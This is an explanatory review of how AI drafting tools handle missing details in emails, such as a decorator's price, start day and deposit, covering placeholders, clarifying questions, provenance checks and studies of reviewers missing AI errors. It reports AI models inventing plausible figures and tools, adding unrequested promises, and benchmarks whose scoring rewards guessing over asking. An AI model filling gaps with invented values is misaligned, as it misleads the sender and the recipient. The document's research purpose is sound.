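The check has to recognise the placeholder, however. Templates use an agreed form, but a language model might write [deposit] in one draft, "XX%" in the next and a row of underscores after that, and a check that looks for curly brackets would miss all three. The fixed catalogue in the German discharge letters addresses this, because the prompt tells the model not to make up other placeholders. But if the decorator pastes a draft from a chat window into an ordinary email program, that program may have no check. A check for any square bracket would catch more placeholders but also flag emails in which the brackets belong, so a warning seems better than a block.

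A block can also annoy people enough that they find a way around it. Connect Care's handbook says that having to delete every comment makes comments a less efficient way to give guidance. It recommends putting the guidance in a dummy optional list, which disappears automatically when the user signs. That is harmless for instructions, but doing the same with a missing price would defeat the purpose of the block. A hurried sender could more easily type 25 into the bracket. The check would pass even if she hadn't thought about the number, because it tests only whether the mark is gone.

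The software also cannot find a gap that the model never marked. If the assistant writes £4,850 without treating the price as missing, the email has no bracket to detect. Goodman and colleagues proposed a broader check, in which the system asks the user to verify all machine-written text before the email goes out. This would cover the £4,850, but the user would have to reread most of the email every time. Goodman and colleagues also expected that people who had come to trust the tool would be less inclined to examine its output.

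Even a placeholder that works as intended leaves the decorator to finish the email later. On Saturday she had Dana's job in mind. If she saves the draft and opens it on Tuesday, the three brackets will still be there, but she may have to look up the price again, and the week she offered will be closer.

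## The case for asking the sender

If the assistant asks the decorator for the price, start day and deposit as soon as she types the instruction, she can probably answer in a few words, and the email will be ready on Saturday with her own figures in it.

Only the sender knows the start date and can decide the deposit amount. Filling in a likely value for either is guessing. A placeholder delays getting the real value from her, while asking her gets it right away.

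The drawback is that she wanted an email and gets questions. How much that matters depends partly on how easy they are to answer.

### Replying to email by answering questions

In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025) tested ResQ, a tool that writes email replies from the user's answers to multiple-choice questions. A language model, GPT-4o, picks out each part of the incoming email that needs a response and writes a question about it, with options. Clicking a question highlights the passage it came from. The user chooses an option, types a different answer or ignores the question, and can also set the tone and length. The model then drafts a reply for the user to edit and send.

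The researchers instruct the model to cover everything the other person asked with as few questions as possible. They also forbid an "other" option, because the user can always type an answer. In one example from the instructions, the other person emails to ask which dates in the coming week would suit, and the options are the seven dates from 10 to 16 July.

In the first study, 12 Japanese adults replied to emails with ResQ, with an AI drafting tool they prompted themselves, and with no AI. Each person answered six emails per method, and the researchers varied the order of the methods. The emails were real formal correspondence from volunteers, such as a request to submit data at work. The researchers added whatever facts a reply would need, including the person's schedule.

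Participants produced more text per second with ResQ than without AI (*d* = 1.38) or with prompts (*d* = 0.65), where *d* is the size of the difference relative to the spread in the data. They also reported a lower workload with ResQ (*d* = 1.12 against no AI and 0.81 against prompts) and typed less into it than into the prompt box. But the study had only 12 participants, the gain in speed over prompts was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), and the workload ratings also varied with the order in which people used the methods.

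Another weakness of the speed measure is that it rewards long replies, because it divides the number of characters in the finished reply by the time taken. Someone who writes 300 characters in 100 seconds scores 3, while someone who writes 600 in 150 seconds scores 4, even though the longer email took 50% longer to write and the decorator would rather have the short one.

Eighteen other people rated the replies for politeness, readability and how well they met the other person's demands. Overall, ResQ's replies scored higher than those written without AI, but not significantly higher than those written with prompts. The average scores for meeting demands were 5.88 out of 7 with ResQ, 5.68 with prompts and 5.19 without AI. None of the ratings specifically measured whether dates and amounts were correct. Participants also had the relevant facts in front of them, so the study didn't test how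 people cope when they have to look up a price or settle on a deposit.

ResQ reduced participants' sense that they had written the reply and controlled its content, compared with both other methods. It is unclear whether ResQ made starting a reply easier, because the paper reports higher barriers with ResQ in its statistical comparison but concludes that ResQ lowered them. Only the interviews clearly support that conclusion.

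In a second study, nine people used ResQ with their own Gmail accounts for five days. The researchers left one out of the analysis because that person had used it only for informal email. The other eight all wanted to keep using it, and some felt that the questions stopped them overlooking requests. Three felt less like the author, while the others felt as much in control as before, which they put down to things like checking the draft carefully. One student later had trouble remembering what she had agreed with her professor by email. The decorator would have the same problem if Dana rang about a deposit that the decorator couldn't remember choosing.

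These results are encouraging about effort, but ResQ had the advantage of an incoming email that already contained the other person's questions. Dana hasn't asked anything, so the decorator's assistant has to identify what an offer needs.

### Finding out what a document lacks

One solution is to give the model a list of requirements. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2026) tested this on a tenant's letter to a landlord, a contract for the sale of goods, and an employment contract with a fixed template. The researchers wrote five flawed texts for each type of document, most of them missing required facts. The model compared each text with the requirements and wrote questions. The researchers answered these themselves, and the model used the answers to produce a corrected document.

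| Document | Questions covered every gap | Final text met the requirements | No invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to landlord | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sale contract | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Employment contract | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The paper appeared online in October 2026, but it comes from a 2025 workshop and the model was a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so current models may well make fewer mistakes. The sample is tiny, and according to the discussion all five sale contracts had the required elements, while the results list only four of five. The individual errors are more informative than the percentages.

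The one incomplete set of questions didn't allow for a sale date that differs from the delivery date. In the paper's example of this error, the seller's text mentions a car and a buyer who will pick it up on 20 December 2024. The model's questions cover which car it is, what it costs, who is selling it and who is liable for defects, but not when the sale takes place. The finished contract gives 20 December as the date of sale.

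Lauritsen and Westermann counted only entirely new facts as invented, so all 15 documents passed even though nobody had supplied a sale date. A careful provenance check would flag that date, but a crude one that looked for the same date anywhere in the seller's text would miss the problem. The decorator's assistant could make the same mistake if it asked for the price and deposit but took "the week of Monday 14 December" to mean a Monday start.

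The model also generated too many questions. Despite instructions to stick to the requirements, some covered how the tenant had contacted the landlord, or what would happen if a buyer never collected a bicycle. Others were about facts already in the text. For the employment contract, the model generated questions about details that the template had fixed, such as the start date, and then often used the answers to change wording that was supposed to stay the same.

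A model can add claims even when the sender's answer is correct. When the tenant said a leak had ruined a computer, the model wrote that the computer was essential for personal and professional activities and that its loss had caused financial harm. The researchers regarded this as embellishment, which some users might want. In an offer, it could cost the decorator money. If she answered "£5,200" and the draft said "£5,200 including all materials", she would have to notice that the draft had added a promise to cover materials.

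The list of requirements also has to be short. If the assistant checked for everything Citizens Advice expects in a quote, it would have to ask the decorator several more questions. She might welcome them for a large contract, but for a three-sentence email she would probably write it herself instead.

### How an earlier scheduling assistant collected details

Even before language models could write whole emails, scheduling assistants had to obtain missing details. *Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017) describes a Microsoft Research service that let people copy an assistant called Cal into an email and leave it to arrange the meeting. A subscriber could ask someone to meet "sometime next week" without giving a day, a time or a length.

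Calendar.help collected each detail from whoever had it. Subscribers set defaults when they signed up, such as their preferred meeting length, and the system read their free times from their calendars. It then emailed the invitee a "ballot" of several free times to choose from. If the subscriber wanted the invitee's phone number on the invitation, the system asked the invitee for it. Staff first wrote these phone number requests by hand, and the researchers made them a standard step after seeing how often they came up.

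People did much of the work behind Cal. When the software couldn't complete a step confidently, it passed the step to a worker, who saw only the information needed for it. If the email didn't contain the answer, the worker could click "I can't answer", and the request went to someone with more scheduling experience, who could write to the participants for more details.

The researchers later tried to extract details automatically from 994 requests. Using simple rules, they extracted the right meeting length from 62% of them and the right time from only 39%, so they treated the extracted times as suggestions for a worker to confirm.

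A current language model would almost certainly do better than those rules. The ballot is still useful, because some details depend on the recipient too. Dana may know that the second floor will be busy until Tuesday. If the decorator is free on several days, the email could offer Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday and let Dana choose. The assistant would still have to ask the decorator which days she is free.

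Asking the recipient is slower than asking the sender, who is already at the keyboard, and recipients don't always reply. In 14% of requests, nobody answered Cal, even after reminders. One job candidate complained to a recruiter that Cal was pushy.

### Before drafting, after drafting or on sending

Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, currently tends to ask the sender questions after writing a first draft. Vargas (2026), in *Copilot in Outlook*, a March post on Microsoft's Outlook blog, explains that Copilot writes the draft directly in the message, asks clarifying questions and updates the text as the user replies. *Draft an email message with Copilot in Outlook*, a Microsoft help page, indicates that questions can also come first, since Copilot responds to a request in the chat by either asking questions or adding a draft. Microsoft (2026) told administrators that it planned to complete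 the worldwide release by the end of August and to switch the feature on by default for people with a Copilot licence. The older desktop version of Outlook was due to get it later in the year.

Vargas lists clarifying questions about the goal, the audience and the tone. These are reasonable, but an answer about tone won't give Copilot the deposit amount the decorator wants. Drafting first could work for missing details too, as long as the tool asks about them and the draft contains no guesses in the meantime.

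If the tool asks before drafting, the decorator never sees those guesses. She gives her price without seeing £4,850, so that figure can't influence her. Asking first also works best when the answer would change the rest of the message. If £5,200 turns out to be an estimate, for example, the email needs different wording throughout. However, the tool has to predict what the email will need before writing it, and if a phone call interrupts the decorator before she answers, she has no draft at all.

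The tool can write the draft first and then ask for the details its sentences need. "Please pay a deposit of" needs an amount, and the decorator can see where her answer will go. The draft should contain a placeholder until she answers, because if it already said 25%, she could ignore the question and send the tool's guess.

Asking when the sender presses Send can catch anything still missing, including a gap in a saved draft that a colleague has opened. But by then the sender thinks she has finished, and may type any plausible figure to get the email out. A late question works better for confirming something that may have changed. If the decorator saved her draft on Saturday and reopened it on Friday 11 December, the draft would offer to start within days, so the tool could ask whether she was still free.

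For her email, the tool should probably write a draft with placeholders straight away, show its questions beside the draft, and check for any placeholders she missed when she goes to send it. It should hold back the draft only when an answer would change most of it.

### Writing the questions

The decorator can answer several short questions in one line, so the tool should normally ask them together. It shouldn't ask for anything it can work out, such as the deposit in pounds, and it should hold back questions that depend on an earlier answer. For example, the deposit's due date doesn't matter until she has decided how much to ask for.

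The form of each question matters too. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) describes a prototype writing assistant that can ask questions with multiple-choice options, a text field or a slider. Multiple choice suits the start day, because the decorator's week has only a few working days. The price needs a text field. A slider for the deposit could influence the answer, because the handle has to start somewhere, and starting it at 25% would suggest that figure to the sender.

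For the email to Dana, the tool could ask:

> I need three details to finish this email. You can answer in one line. (1) What is the total price, in pounds? (2) Which day will you start, from Monday 14 to Friday 18 December? (3) How much deposit do you want, as a percentage or an amount? If you haven't decided something, you can write "not decided yet".

The second question lists every weekday in the week she named, which avoids guessing when she is free. If she works weekends, she can type Saturday. The third question gives no figures. "Is a 25% deposit all right?" would be quicker to answer, but she could say yes without considering any other amount.

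Retrieved values need the same care. Suppose the tool has found the October quotation but has no record of Dana's call about the harder-wearing paint. If the prompt reads "Is the price still £4,600?", she may say yes out of habit. A better prompt is "What is the price now? Your quotation of 12 October was £4,600." It gives her the same information but makes her state a figure, so she is more likely to remember the extra £600.

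The tool has to accept "not decided yet" as an answer. If it requires a number before continuing, the sender may type one just to get past the question, and the tool can't detect that she didn't mean it. The "I can't answer" button in Calendar.help gave workers a similar way to avoid guessing. If the sender doesn't respond at all, she may have missed the question, so the tool should keep the placeholder.

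Say she replies "£5,200, Wednesday, not decided yet". The tool can ask whether she wants to wait or tell Dana that the amount will follow. If she chooses the second, it could write:

> Dear Dana,
>
> I would be glad to repaint your second-floor offices. The price for the work is £5,200, and I can start on Wednesday 16 December. I will need a deposit to confirm the booking and will let you know the amount by [date].
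>
> Kind regards

The decorator still has to supply one date, but Dana won't receive a deposit figure that nobody chose.

### When the options are invented

The tool could instead have offered deposits of 20%, 25% and 30% as buttons. It had no record of the decorator's usual terms, so those figures would have been guesses, like the 25% in the original draft. If the decorator had clicked 25%, Dana could have received the same deposit request that the tool would have written without asking.

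The invented figure would also be harder to detect, because a provenance check would trace the 25% to the decorator's answer and pass it. If she later disputed the deposit, the record would show that she had chosen it, even though she might have given it no more thought than she would have given a figure already in the text.

Still, the click has some value. She learns from the question that she never specified a deposit, and she can see from the three buttons that the amount is open. People choose from printed forms all the time, and we normally treat their choices as their own. But one participant in the ResQ study said, "I barely thought about the counterpart because I only selected options". That is one person's remark about a different kind of email, but it is a reason not to rely on the click alone.

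A better solution is for the tool to offer a value only if it follows from the sender's instruction or comes from her records, and to name the source in the second case. The five weekdays meet this test. "25%, as on your last three invoices" would also meet it if those invoices existed, though the decorator might still want different terms for Dana. Otherwise the tool should leave the field empty, and she can fill in a percentage with two keystrokes. It should never select an option in advance. If she asks for ideas, she will know that the figures are suggestions.

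The software could also record whether she typed a value or chose it from a list, and where the list came from. A provenance check could then distinguish a deposit she typed from one the model had suggested. Neither precaution would help with the sale date in the car contract, because the model never prompted her for it.

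## Can a model tell that a detail is missing?

A model will insert a placeholder or ask for a detail only if it recognises that the detail is missing. The model that drafted the car contract did not ask for a sale date because it had already used the delivery date as one. In tests, some current models recognise missing details nearly every time, while others fill in a plausible value. The difference seems to depend more on how developers train a model than on its size.

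### Why models tend to write a value

A language model learns to write letters largely from finished ones. Before a customer received a quotation, somebody measured the rooms, priced the paint and worked out a figure, but the letter includes the figure without that work. From thousands of such letters, a model can learn that an amount follows "The price for the work is £" and roughly how large it tends to be. It gets little evidence that the writer had to find the amount out first. Blank templates exist too, but a model told to write to Dana is being asked for something much closer to a finished letter.

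In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical reason to expect such errors. ("Hallucination" is the usual term for a plausible but false statement from a model.) A model can learn facts that follow patterns, such as the rules of spelling, but birthdays are arbitrary, so knowing many of them doesn't help predict another. The paper argues that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with only that training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The decorator's price for Dana's offices appears nowhere in the training text, so the model can't learn it there, but it can learn what prices look like and produce a believable one.

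Developers then train the model further and compare it with others on tests. According to Kalai and colleagues, most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a test asks what deposit a decorator wants, and 25% has a 30% chance of being right. The expected scores are:

guess: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

"I don't know": 0

A guess can't score worse than an admission of ignorance, so developers who pick models by their scores will tend to pick the ones that guess. The paper's remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the test's instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

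*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and the guess of 25% scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. "I don't know" still scores zero, so it is now the better answer.

Tests of correspondence need a further change, because the deposit has no right answer until the decorator chooses one. If a test came from a real email in which she had asked for 25%, a grader that compared drafts with that email would reward a lucky guess and mark down the placeholder [deposit, % of price]. The test has to give credit for asking. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes one such test, AskBench, which starts from a question with a known answer, removes or blurs a detail that matters, and lists every point the assistant would need to raise. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) similarly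 uses a model to judge whether an assistant asked for deliberately withheld details before using any tools.

Developers can also put such questions in the training data. In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) have a model write requests that lack a required detail, along with the question that would obtain it. In their example, a user wants to know the monthly payment on a $35,000 car at 5.2% interest. The assistant asks for the down payment and the loan term, and runs the calculation only after the user answers $8,000 and 60 months. Finished letters don't show the writer asking for missing details and waiting for the answer.

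### How often models ask

The closest measurements come from tests of *tool calls*, in which a model operates another program by filling in named fields, such as the amount and payee for a bank transfer. If the user hasn't given the amount, the model should ask for it.

In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 26 models on 200 conversations from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used set of tool-calling tests. In each conversation, one of the user's messages lacks a value that a tool requires, and the next message supplies it. The table gives results for seven of the models.

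| Model | Asked a question | Passed the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 24.0% | 38.5% |
| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5% | 74.5% |
| Hammer-2.1-1.5B | 0.0% | 9.5% |

xLAM-2-70b, a model specialised for tool calls, had the best pass rate even though it hardly ever asked for missing details. The benchmark mainly compares the final state of a simulated system with the correct one, and it does not score the turn in which the model should have asked. A model can therefore fill the field with something like "my_token", receive the real value in the next message and still pass. Anyone choosing a model by its pass rate would choose the one that guesses, which is the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe. GPT-5's low pass rate mostly reflects mistakes it made after asking.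 Once the decorator has sent Dana's email, the model cannot replace a guess in it with the real value.

Size made little difference. Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, all produced a question in 78.5% to 84% of conversations. The rate was 84% for Qwen3-8B but 0.5% for Hammer-2.1-7B, a model of about the same size specialized for tool calling. Newer versions don't necessarily have higher rates either, as GPT-5.4's was less than half of GPT-5's.

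These rates also depend on the test. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 asked a question in all 36 customer-service tasks in which a simulated customer withheld information until asked. That may be an easier test, because a customer-service assistant nearly always has to ask for something, such as an order number. The scoring was also lenient, since a question anywhere in the conversation counted, even if it didn't concern the missing value.

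### How often models infer or invent

*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what models write when they don't ask for a missing detail. The researchers took 600 correct runs for each of four older models, including GPT-4o-mini, and removed the first or last detail from the user's request. The tool inputs then strayed from the task in 42% to 59% of cases, compared with 4% to 21% when the researchers only added distracting information. The models left out a needed input in only 3% to 10% of cases. The researchers conclude that models fill in the missing value by generating text.

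Some removals did no harm. In one request, "(ja)" was removed from "Japanese language (ja)", but a model could still work out the code from "Japanese". In other cases, a model used a second tool to look up the missing detail. These values were derived or retrieved, like the week of 14 December and the October price. A test that gives credit only for asking questions would count these responses as failures.

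In *CONFETTI*, Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to check whether the conversation explicitly mentioned each value that a model had passed to a tool. The benchmark has 109 conversations written by people, with 86 tools, though only 11 conversations centre on missing information. The share of values the judge accepted ranged from 36.3% for Claude 3 Haiku to 72.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are 2024 models, and the rates cover all 109 conversations. The judge also accepted only 83.1% of the values that human annotators had entered, so a rejected value wasn't necessarily invented.

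The best evidence on the newest models comes from *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 website tasks. A simulated user described each task in their own words, sometimes left out a requirement, and answered any questions. Over 3,330 runs, the models asked 609 questions, about one for every five or six runs, and only 24% of those questions were about something the user had left out.

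The problem remained when the researchers required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. The average share of requirements it met on the reworded tasks went from 43.4% to 42.1%. If an assistant asks a decorator about the tone of an email and then makes up the deposit amount, the question hasn't helped.

Missing details did not explain every error in the same study. The researchers examined the runs that scored lower than the same model had with the original wording. In 17.1% of them, the model lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned. In 59.9%, it acted on what the user said and still got something wrong. So even if the decorator states every figure in her instruction, she may still need to compare the draft with it.

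All these rates also depend on the surrounding software. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran seven benchmarks in one common setup, using 15 models in total. On a retail customer-service test, GPT-4o's score fell from 61.2% to 28.7%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. *UniACE* groups failures under broad headings such as "tool invocation error", so its main results don't show how often models asked for, inferred or invented missing details. But they suggest that a rate measured in one product may not hold in another that uses the same model.

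### Does reasoning help?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasoning Trap* that training for reasoning can make an error related to filling in missing details much more common. Reasoning might still help, since a model that lists what an offer needs could notice that it has no price.

In one experiment, researchers wrote requests that could be answered only with a particular tool, such as one that gives the current time in a named village, and then gave the model no tools. The correct response was to admit that it couldn't help. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead invented a tool or its output in 34.8% of cases. After reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on tool use, the rate was 41.4% without a reasoning step and 90.2% with one. Training on mathematics problems without tools also raised the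 rate. The model's ability to follow ordinary instructions hardly changed, so a general decline doesn't explain the result.

This was a small model, and inventing a tool isn't the same as inventing a deposit. The effect was also much weaker in some other models. Qwen3-32B invented tools in 8.8% of cases with its reasoning mode on and 5.1% with it off. GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, and it asked in nearly every one of the Berkeley conversations. The finding is a reason to test a reasoning model for this fault before relying on it, but not to assume that the model has it. The fault may be hard to remove, though. Yin and colleagues report that prompt instructions barely helped, and that further training reduced the inventions but made the model substantially less useful.

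### From tool inputs to emails

Gaps should be harder for a model to notice in an email than in a tool call, because a tool comes with a list of required fields that the model can check the request against. But an email gives the model more ways to be honest about a gap. It can write [deposit, % of price] or "I will confirm the amount by Wednesday", neither of which fits in a field that accepts only numbers. So we can't tell from the tool-calling rates whether models invent details more or less often in emails. The differences between models probably do carry over to emails, because they seem to come from training.

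Tests on actual letters are small or old, such as Lauritsen and Westermann's and the one in which *LaMPost*'s model invented names. *CONFETTI* instructs its judge to check the content of any email a model generates, but the published rates combine emails with all other inputs.

A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could take a few hundred real emails, write the instruction behind each one, and delete one detail from each instruction. They would then count how often each tool asks for the detail, leaves a placeholder, works it out, finds it in the records, omits it from the email or invents it. Some instructions should be left complete, because otherwise a tool that always asked a question would get a perfect score.

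### A provenance check, step by step

If a model may not notice a gap while it is writing, software can look for unsupported values afterwards. This is easier in one way, because an invented price is there on the page. A provenance check could work like this:

1. Extract every date, weekday, amount, percentage, name, reference and account number from the draft. Split any phrase that makes two claims, such as "Monday 14 December".
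2. Search the instruction, the email thread and the sender's records for text that supports each item *in the same role*. A delivery date doesn't support a sale date, even if the two match.
3. Label the item *given* if the instruction or thread states it, *retrieved* if it comes from another record, *derived* if it follows from supported values, and otherwise *unsupported*.
4. Replace each unsupported item with a labelled placeholder or a question to the sender.
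5. When the sender has supplied the values, recalculate every sum and compare every weekday with the calendar.

The derived label needs a strict definition. A value *v* is derived if a stated rule *f* gives

*v* = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

with only one possible answer, and every input *x* is itself given, retrieved or derived.

For the decorator's original draft, the first four steps produce this:

| Item | Support found | Label | Result |
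|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | "Write to Dana Reyes" | Given | Keep |
| Second-floor offices | "repaint the second-floor offices" | Given | Keep |
| £4,850 | None | Unsupported | [total price, £] |
| Week of 14 December | "the week after next", typed on 5 December | Derived | Keep |
| Monday | None | Unsupported | [day] |
| 25% | None | Unsupported | [deposit, % of price] |
| £1,212.50 | 25% of £4,850, both unsupported | Unsupported | Remove until calculable |

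Suppose she fills the gaps with £5,200, 30% and "Tuesday 16 December". The last step calculates a deposit of £1,560 and finds that 16 December is a Wednesday, so the tool asks which day she means. This step would have found nothing wrong with the original draft, because the invented values are consistent with each other.

### How strict the check should be

*CAST* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, contains a much stricter version of this check. The judge may accept only values that appear word for word in the permitted sources, and may not rely on common sense or typical defaults. That would catch the 25%. It would also reject 14 December, because the decorator wrote "the week after next", and the £1,560, because she typed only the price and the percentage.

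A looser judge might accept 25% as "derived from normal trade practice". Requiring a single possible answer prevents this, since 10% or 20% would fit trade practice equally well. "The week after next" meets the requirement because it has only one possible answer on the calendar once the tool has settled which day the week starts on.

False alarms matter as well. If a judge wrongly rejected 17% of sound values, as the human entries in *CONFETTI* suggest it might, and its errors were independent, an email with five sound values would trigger at least one false alarm about 60% of the time:

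1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.61

The true rate could be lower, because some of the annotators' values may have lacked support, and a current model should judge better than GPT-4o-mini. Even so, a sender who gets a false alarm in every other email will soon dismiss the warnings.

Zhao and colleagues tested something similar on tool calls, using a detector that flagged any call that used an unavailable tool or a value the model hadn't been given. In one version, the software replaced a flagged call with a fixed refusal at the point where information was missing. Across six models and two kinds of gap, the pass rate rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 13 percentage points, and fell in none. In another version, the software cancelled the first flagged call wherever it occurred and told the model to respond without a tool. The pass rate fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons. For the five open models, between half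 and nearly nine-tenths of these cancellations came at a point where the model should have called a tool.

The benchmark marks where information is missing, which helped the successful version, but an email tool won't have those marks. Still, the experiment supports removing the unsupported value and leaving the rest of the draft alone. A tool that rewrote the whole message after every flag could easily spoil the parts that were right.

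### Why a format check passes £4,850

Much business software already checks what people and programs enter, but usually only its form. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) gives an algorithm for such a check. The algorithm rejects a call if the tool doesn't exist, if the call includes a field the tool doesn't have or omits a required one, or if a value has the wrong type or is outside the permitted range.

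Suppose the decorator's invoicing software has a "create quotation" tool with a required price field that accepts any positive number. The tool would reject a call with no price, or with "lots" as the price, but it would accept either £4,850 or £48.50. A range limit might catch £48.50, but it wouldn't catch £4,850, which is an ordinary price for the job.

Iyer designed the check to stop invented tools and fields, which it does well, but acknowledges a similar limit. If a model confuses two tools and the inputs it supplies for one happen to fit the other, no check of this kind can detect the mistake, because the call differs from a correct one only in what the user intended. A format check might even do harm when a detail is missing, because it rejects an empty price and the model can pass on the next try by making one up.

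### What a provenance check misses

The outdated £4,600 from the October quotation would still pass. The tool can reduce this risk by searching later messages for mentions of the price, but that wouldn't find a change Dana made by phone.

A figure that belongs to another customer can also pass the check. To keep the dental practice's 30% deposit out of Dana's email, the check has to match the customer and the job as well as the figure. That takes judgement, so a language model would probably have to do it, and that model might make the same mistake as the one that wrote the draft.

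The check covers only what is in the draft, so it wouldn't detect that the VAT and expiry details are missing. It would also miss a promise with no figure or name, such as "including all materials", unless the first step extracted commitments too.

The check will sometimes flag a value that is right. If the decorator did mean Monday, she has to retype a day the draft already had, which takes a few seconds. An outdated price or another customer's deposit is more serious, because the check labels it as retrieved and leaves it in the email, where only the decorator is likely to catch it.

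## Do senders catch invented details before sending?

The decorator can stop a wrong price or deposit from reaching Dana only if she notices it in the draft and corrects it. The case for filling gaps depends on her doing both. Researchers don't appear to have tested whether senders do this with offers or invoices, but they have tested doctors who check AI-drafted replies to patients, and the doctors missed many errors.

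### Doctors checking replies to patients

Patients at many American clinics can write to their doctor through a secure website called a patient portal. At some clinics, a language model drafts the reply, and the doctor can edit and send it or write a new one. The patient may act on the exact words the doctor sends.

Biro, Handley and colleagues simulated the review of AI-drafted replies to patients in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 practising primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed and edited 18 drafts. Four drafts contained serious errors: one misspelt a medicine's name, one gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic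 emergency for a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of 20 physicians missed the error in each of four faulty drafts, and between seven and nine sent each draft unchanged. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

Senders can edit a draft without checking it. At least 13 physicians missed the error in each faulty draft, but at most nine sent it unedited, so at least four changed something else and left the error in. If the decorator softens the greeting and shortens a sentence, she may feel that she has gone through the email properly without asking where the £4,850 came from.

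In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use, although all but one had sent at least one error. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' attention may have slipped because most of the drafts were fine. If so, a more accurate tool could make each remaining error harder to catch. Four of the 18 drafts in the experiment were faulty, which is a high rate. A decorator whose last 50 drafts were priced correctly would have much less reason to check the next one.

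Two of the four errors were failures to raise the alarm, which have no close equivalent in an email about painting. The other two are more like wrong values. Outdated vaccination advice resembles the £4,600 from the October quotation, and a misspelt medicine is a wrong detail visible in the text. Most of the physicians missed those two as well.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical notes, reports a more hopeful result, with human review cutting clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians may remember what they said and can check the transcript against that, whereas a drafted reply contains advice that nobody has given yet. The review also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, which would apply to the missing VAT details in the decorator's offer.

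### Used and discarded drafts

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, studied 1,570 messages that patients had sent to Stanford Health Care, along with the AI draft and the clinician's actual reply to each. They used a language model to check the drafts for 59 types of error. The 132 drafts that clinicians used contained 36 errors, or 0.27 per draft, while the 1,438 they discarded contained 989, or 0.69 per draft.

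Some errors were much rarer in the drafts that clinicians used. A wrong name in the greeting was less common by 2.3 percentage points, and data from the wrong patient by 2.4 points. Subtler errors were more common in these drafts, by 1.1 points for failing to escalate a worrying case and 0.9 points for departing from clinical guidelines. Chen and colleagues had expected clinicians to reject drafts with obvious flaws and let subtle errors through, and they consider this confirmed.

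The result for names seems believable, since a clinician who sees "Dear Susan" above a reply to Maria will probably notice the mistake. The result for subtle errors is less certain, because 1.1 percentage points of 132 drafts is one or two drafts. The error counts are also rough, because the model and a physician assigned exactly the same error types to only 50 of the 100 messages the physician reviewed.

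Even with perfect counts, the comparison wouldn't show how often clinicians catch an error. The errors are in the drafts, and a clinician who used a draft may have corrected it before sending. Nor does a lower rate of wrong names in used drafts prove that anybody noticed the names. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 drafts, of which 200 are incomplete. Twenty of the incomplete drafts have the wrong name, as do 8 of the 800 complete ones. The clinicians discard every incomplete draft and use half of the complete ones, without ever looking at the greeting:

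used: 4 wrong names in 400 drafts = 1%

discarded: 24 wrong names in 600 drafts = 4%

The used drafts look four times better on names, even though nobody checked one.

Clinicians have many reasons to discard a draft besides invented details. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared drafts from three small models with clinicians' own replies. When the models had no special prompting or training, only 7% to 12% of the content in their drafts matched the clinicians' replies. A busy doctor may delete such a draft even if it contains no mistakes.

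Clinicians normally use few of the replies that AI drafts for them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists live trials in which they used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. In the trial with 17.5%, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. The simulated exercise required doctors to deal with every draft, so it may exaggerate how often they send one unedited in practice. But the decorator's situation is closer to the exercise, because she asked for her email and intends to send it, whereas the clinic's software drafts replies that no doctor has requested.

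### When the draft is "not completely wrong"

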